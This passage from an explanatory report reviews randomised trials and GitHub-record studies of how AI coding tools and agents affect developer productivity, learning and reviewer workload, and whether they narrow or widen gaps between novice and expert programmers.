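It also can't test skill compression, because it had no novices. Its 19% slowdown and Copilot's 26% gain don't show that AI helps ordinary developers and hinders experts, because the two studies used different tools, tasks and measures of output. A newcomer to the same projects might have saved hours, or might have lost even more time than the experts by accepting changes that reviewers would later reject.

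### The second METR trial

METR started a new trial in August 2025, as coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex were spreading among open-source developers. Becker, Rush and colleagues reported the results the following February in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026). Ten developers from the first trial and 47 new ones submitted more than 800 tasks from 143 projects. With AI, tasks took an estimated 18% less time for the returning developers (38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new ones (15% less to 9% more), and both uncertainty ranges include zero.

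METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they were withholding tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one admitted avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. One participant completed none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the selection bias worse. Developers who worked on something else while an agent was running also had trouble saying how long each task had taken.

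METR nevertheless thinks developers are probably faster with AI now. Its raw estimates had moved in that direction, and participants described larger benefits. METR also reasons that the missing people and tasks are the ones with the most to gain, so the true speed-up is probably larger than the measured one. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) makes a stronger claim, that the new data suggest recent models speed developers up materially.

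The argument from missing tasks depends on developers knowing where AI helps, and in the first trial they were badly wrong about its average effect. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside reanalysis by a blogger, provides a partial check. It estimated a speed-up of 6% across the whole sample, 12% on tasks where developers had predicted that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. Their predictions therefore seem to have been somewhat informative, which supports METR's reasoning. But TFD tried several ways of dividing the tasks, preferred one that gave a large difference, and gave no margins of error. The one-hour cut-off also selects long tasks, because AI can't save an hour on a task that would take less than an hour without it.

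TFD also estimated that the developer who gained most was 25% faster with AI. It arrived at a rough overall speed-up of 20% by assuming that half the potential data was missing and that the missing half resembled the most favourable results in the sample. This hypothetical calculation doesn't show whether the developers who gained most were stronger or weaker programmers.

Selection affected the first trial as well. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant recalled holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk having to do without AI, so the 19% slowdown may leave out some of the work on which AI would have helped most. In the second trial, the estimated speed-up was smaller for new developers than for returning ones, even though many of the new developers worked on smaller and younger projects, where METR's earlier explanation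 would predict larger gains. The ranges overlap so much that this difference could easily be chance.

METR's later estimates don't show who benefits. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers that spring. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI and producing work worth 1.4 to 2 times as much, depending on how the question was worded. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier gap between believed and measured gains, reported the smallest gains. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, inferred from an eightfold rise in code output at Anthropic that coding agents had probably more than doubled its researchers' productivity. That estimate depends on how much the extra code is worth, and others at METR disagree with it.

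METR's most recent experiment is *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published in November. Participants had eight hours to speed up a script for training an AI model, using one of two Anthropic models chosen at random. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, took about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Everyone had AI and nobody could choose the task, so the pilot avoids the main problem with the second trial, but it measures only the advantage of one model over the other.

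### Learning a new library

Programmers also have to keep learning, and AI may hinder that. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 mostly junior developers two coding tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them knew. A randomly chosen half could use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI, and the AI group scored 50% on average, compared with 67% for the others. The AI group had finished the tasks only slightly faster, and the difference wasn't statistically significant.

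The widest gap was on questions about debugging. Developers without AI ran into more errors while coding and had to work out the causes, which Shen and Tamkin think helped them learn. Among developers with AI, those who asked it to explain concepts did much better on the quiz than those who had it write the code. That comparison is weaker evidence, because developers chose how to use the assistant and the curious ones might have learned more anyway.

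Customer support agents did appear to learn from AI, but they saw good replies to similar problems many times a day for months, and they could benefit by copying a good phrase or question without knowing why it worked. Shen and Tamkin tested understanding after a single session, and a developer can paste in working code without understanding it. A programmer also needs to understand code to check AI's work. A junior developer could therefore come closer to a senior one in finished tasks while falling further behind in spotting bad changes, although we can't tell from a quiz taken straight after the session whether that difference would last.

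## Evidence from the records of working developers

Randomised trials with programmers have been small or limited to one tool. Records from GitHub, the website where most open-source developers store and share their code, cover far more people and several generations of AI tools. But these developers chose when to use AI, so researchers have to estimate what they would have done without it. Two of the largest studies of these records seem to reach opposite conclusions about who gains.

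### Veterans gained in one study, the least active in another

GitHub doesn't show whether a person or an AI wrote a piece of code, so Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a classifier to tell the difference. They started with Python functions (blocks of code that each do one job) that people wrote in 2018, before capable AI coding tools existed. One language model described each function in English, and a second wrote a new function from the description. The classifier then learned to distinguish the new functions from the originals. Given one function of each kind, it identifies the AI-written one about 96% of the time.

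The final version, published in *Science* in 2026, covers 160,097 developers. Beginners used AI for 37% of their code and experienced developers for 27%, but output rose with AI use only among the experienced developers. The 2025 preprint had put AI use at 41% and 28%. It estimated that having AI write 30% of a developer's functions was associated with 2.4% more commits per quarter on average, and it suggested that heavier use by less experienced developers would narrow productivity gaps, other things equal. The later result undercuts that suggestion, because beginners used AI more without producing more.

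Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found the largest percentage gains at the other end. They used Microsoft's internal records and public traces, such as a configuration file that Claude Code reads, to work out when more than 100,000 developers adopted each tool. They paired each adopter with someone who had been similarly active a year earlier. Five to seven months after adoption, autocomplete had raised commits by an estimated 36% and interactive coding agents by 109%. The table splits developers into quarters by how often they committed code before adoption. The extra commits are the starting average multiplied by the percentage gain, so they are approximate.

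| Earlier activity | Autocomplete: commits a week before | Gain | Extra commits a week | Interactive agents: commits a week before | Gain | Extra commits a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least active quarter | 0.9 | 85% | 0.8 | 0.4 | 217% | 0.9 |
| Second | 3.3 | 26% | 0.9 | 1.5 | 113% | 1.7 |
| Third | 7.8 | 21% | 1.6 | 4.2 | 79% | 3.3 |
| Most active quarter | 24.4 | 21% | 5.1 | 20.7 | 62% | 12.8 |

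With autocomplete, the most active quarter of developers went from committing about 27 times as often as the least active quarter to about 18 times as often. But the difference between them grew from 23.5 commits a week to roughly 28.

The figure of 12.8 extra commits with interactive agents is probably much too high. Demirer and colleagues average each person's percentage gain, so developers who started with few commits can raise the average a lot. If one developer goes from 1 commit to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, though together they produce only 11% more. When the researchers measured the gains in commits directly, the most active tenth gained 11.6%. That tenth must have averaged at least as many commits as the top quarter, so it probably gained at least 2.4 commits a week. That is more than the least active quarter gained, so the gap in commits probably widened,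 but by far less than the table suggests.

Some of the measured gain may have nothing to do with AI, because people often pick up new tools at the start of a busy spell. To check for this, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on two products without AI features. Commits rose by 14% after developers subscribed to GitHub Pro, a paid account, and by 23% after they adopted Docker, which packages software so that it runs the same way on any machine. The GitHub Pro estimate is not statistically significant, and Docker itself may make people more productive. Both increases are far smaller than the 109% gain with interactive agents. But the most active autocomplete users gained only 21%, about the same as people who adopted Docker.

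### Why the two studies can both be right

The Daniotti preprint sorts developers by years on GitHub, whereas Demirer and colleagues sort them by commits in the eleven weeks before adoption. Someone who joined GitHub in 2012 and now publishes a little code each month is experienced by the first measure and among the least active by the second. Demirer and colleagues also required developers to have committed code at least eleven weeks before adopting a tool. This excludes accounts opened just to try AI, and probably many true beginners.

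They also measure AI use differently. Daniotti and colleagues compare each developer's output across quarters in which AI wrote more or less of their code. They point out that classifier errors probably make the estimated effect of AI use too small. Busy spells can also distort the results by making the effect of adoption look too large. Their sample covers only Python, and the main estimates are for US developers.

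The two studies may not conflict on coding agents, because the Daniotti data end in December 2024, just before agents became common. The studies disagree mainly about autocomplete and chatbots. The evidence from Demirer and colleagues is weakest for autocomplete, because its effect is closest to that of the products without AI.

Neither study measures baseline skill. Low activity on public GitHub projects is an especially poor proxy for low skill, because a senior engineer at a bank may write excellent code in private projects all week and publish one small fix at the weekend. Developers also have different commit habits. Demirer and colleagues found that only 24% of people using autonomous agents in November 2025 showed up as users in public projects. About 73% of these developers' agent use was public, but the records may miss a very different group who work only in private.

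### From commits to releases

More commits don't necessarily mean more finished software. Among developers who adopted interactive agents, lines of code rose by 741%, commits by 109%, pull requests by 65% and releases (numbered versions of a program published for others to use) by 20%. Adding up the effects of autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents, Demirer and colleagues estimate gains of 180% in commits and 30% in releases.

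Their explanation is that each stage needs human effort as well as the output of the stage before it. If AI multiplies output at one stage by $G_{s-1}$ and people put in the same effort as before at the next, output there is multiplied by

$$G_s = \left[\theta\, G_{s-1}^{\rho} + (1-\theta)\right]^{1/\rho}$$

where $\theta$ is how heavily the stage depends on earlier output, and $\rho$ reflects how easily that output can replace human effort. The values that best fit the autocomplete data are $\theta = 0.75$ and $\rho = -3$, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for human effort. Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by about 3.3. Applying the formula once gives 1.5 times as many files changed, and applying it four more times gives 1.09 times as many releases, close to the measured 10% gain. With these values, even an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by less than 10%.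 Agents do better than that because they also help with later stages, such as preparing pull requests.

The formula describes the pattern well, but human bottlenecks may not be the only cause. Docker adopters show a similar decline, from 183% more lines of code to 23% more commits and 12% more releases. The release figures also come from a different group, because the economists could calculate a percentage only for developers who had published a release in the weeks before adoption, which for Claude Code was 2,800 of roughly 17,000 adopters. These developers were probably more active than the rest, and more active developers had smaller percentage gains.

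The pattern of who benefits is also different for releases. Among people who had published the fewest, releases rose by 59% after they adopted interactive agents, while the tenth who had published the most showed no detectable change. The most prolific tenth therefore gained less than the least prolific group, both in percentage terms and in number of releases. One possible reason is that busy projects often publish on a fixed schedule. If a team releases a version every two weeks, AI may let it fit more into each version without changing the number of releases.

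Software that does get released may also go unused. Demirer and colleagues found that before agents spread, between 30,000 and 50,000 new iPhone apps came out each month, and that by April 2026 the number had risen to about 100,000. Total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise, and the share with fewer than ten ratings grew from 79% to 86%. The new apps may be worse, or there may be too many for users to find.

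### The burden on reviewers

A developer who adopts all three kinds of tool opens about 2.5 times as many pull requests as before. In a shared project, one of the most experienced developers often has to review them.

Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers*, argue that this shift began with the first version of Copilot. They studied open-source projects owned by Microsoft between July 2020 and July 2022. In the second year, Copilot was available as a limited preview that officially supported five programming languages, so they compared projects and contributors using those languages with those using other languages, such as Java and C++. Core contributors, the top quarter by earlier commits, made 19% fewer commits and reviewed 6.5% more pull requests. Commits from the least active quarter rose by 43.5%. Pull requests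 also needed 2.4% more changes after submission.

The study doesn't establish that Copilot caused this apparent skill compression at the experts' expense, because nobody recorded who was using the tool. Xu and colleagues report that access during the preview went mainly to Microsoft and GitHub employees and to maintainers of popular projects, so many of the least active contributors may not have had access.

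The fall in commits also looks too large for extra reviewing to explain. Core contributors had averaged 976 commits and 166 reviews a year, and by the researchers' estimate they did about 10 more reviews and made 164 fewer commits. Reviewing a pull request would have to take as long as writing 16 commits. Some of the fall may be regression to the mean, because the core group consists of people who had just had a busy year. The main regression, as written, removes a monthly trend common to all contributors but not one specific to the core group. (The article also says that core contributors' commits fell by 42.9% relative to everyone else's, but its own coefficient implies 30%.)

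Reviewing is still a plausible bottleneck, and there are more recent signs of strain. Xu and colleagues mention cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, which stopped paying rewards for bug reports in January 2026 after AI-generated reports overwhelmed its reviewers. *Does AI-Assisted Coding Deliver?* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) found that open-source projects that adopted Cursor sped up temporarily, but their code became more complex and stayed that way. More complex code makes later changes harder to review.

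If experts move from writing code to checking it, commit counts will understate what they contribute. A study could then find that weaker developers are catching up in commits while the project increasingly depends on a few people who can tell whether a change is safe.

### Experience and expertise with agents

Experienced developers seem to get more usable code from agents than less experienced ones do. In *AI Agents and Higher-Order Work*, University of Chicago economist Suproteem Sarkar studied developers using Cursor's agent. Developers accepted the agent's code about 6% more often for each additional 6.6 years of experience, according to *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?*, a newsletter summary of the study. With autocomplete, less experienced developers accepted more of the suggestions. Companies using the agent also merged 39% more pull requests.

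Sarkar's explanation involves planning. Developers can judge an autocomplete suggestion on the spot, but they have to describe the whole job to an agent. LeadDev, a news site for engineering managers, reports that nearly two thirds of the first messages sent to the agent asked it to write code, and that experienced developers were more likely to ask for a plan. People who planned first had more of the agent's code accepted. But developers with 6.6 more years of experience were only 1.6 percentage points more likely to send a planning message, so planning can explain only part of the difference.

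Accepting more code doesn't necessarily mean gaining more from AI. Experienced developers may describe tasks better, choose tasks that suit the agent, or work on projects where its code fits more easily. An acceptance rate also doesn't measure how long the same work would have taken without the agent.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) looks at whether people got what they wanted in about 400,000 interactive sessions with Claude Code between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude read each transcript and rated how well the user seemed to understand the task, from novice to expert, so a senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language would count as a beginner. Claude also judged whether the session had succeeded. A "verified" success also needed firm evidence, such as passing tests, a matching commit or the user's confirmation.

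Among sessions of similar type, subject and estimated value, novices reached verified success in 15%, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. Most of the difference was between novices and intermediates, so a working knowledge of the problem seems to matter more than mastery of it. When sessions ran into trouble, experts still reached verified success 15% of the time, compared with 4% for novices. Novices gave up without any code in 19% of these sessions, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

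Being a professional programmer mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for people in other jobs. This fits the idea that domain expertise becomes more important once AI can write the code. But Claude judged each session against the user's own goal, and a lawyer's script for finding missing clauses in contracts may be much easier to get right than an engineer's change to a payment system. People outside software who choose to use a coding agent are also unlikely to be typical of their professions.

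Anthropic was studying its own product, and the same model rated both expertise and success from the same transcript. One sign of expertise was what the user asked Claude to check, so someone who asks for tests looks more expert and also produces the kind of evidence that verified success requires. Another sign was whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, which may depend partly on how well the session was going. On the looser measure of at least partial success, which needs no firm evidence, novices reached 77% and the more expert groups 91% to 92%.

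The study also didn't compare these results with work done without AI, so the remaining gap doesn't show whether AI widened or narrowed it. For example, a success rate of 15% for novices and 33% for experts leaves a gap of 18 percentage points. If novices would have succeeded 2% of the time without Claude Code and experts 25%, AI narrowed the gap from 23 points. If those rates would have been 14% and 20%, AI widened it from 6 points.

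### How well the records reflect current agents

All of these records predate the agents that developers were using in late 2026, and the effects have changed with the models. Among the earliest adopters of Claude Code in the study by Demirer and colleagues, the gain in commits held fairly steady for months and then rose sharply when Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025. *Better AI models enable more ambitious work*, by Melas-Kyriazi, describes a follow-up that Sarkar worked on with Cursor, covering 500 companies from July 2025 to March 2026. After the release of Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, developers sent Cursor's agent 44% more messages a week, and the increase was concentrated in more complex tasks.

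Agents have kept improving since then, as METR's pilot with Fable 5 showed, but better agents don't necessarily narrow the gaps between users. Over the seven months Anthropic studied, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. In sessions that produced code, success rates rose both for people in software jobs and for everyone else, and the gap between the two groups stayed at about five points.
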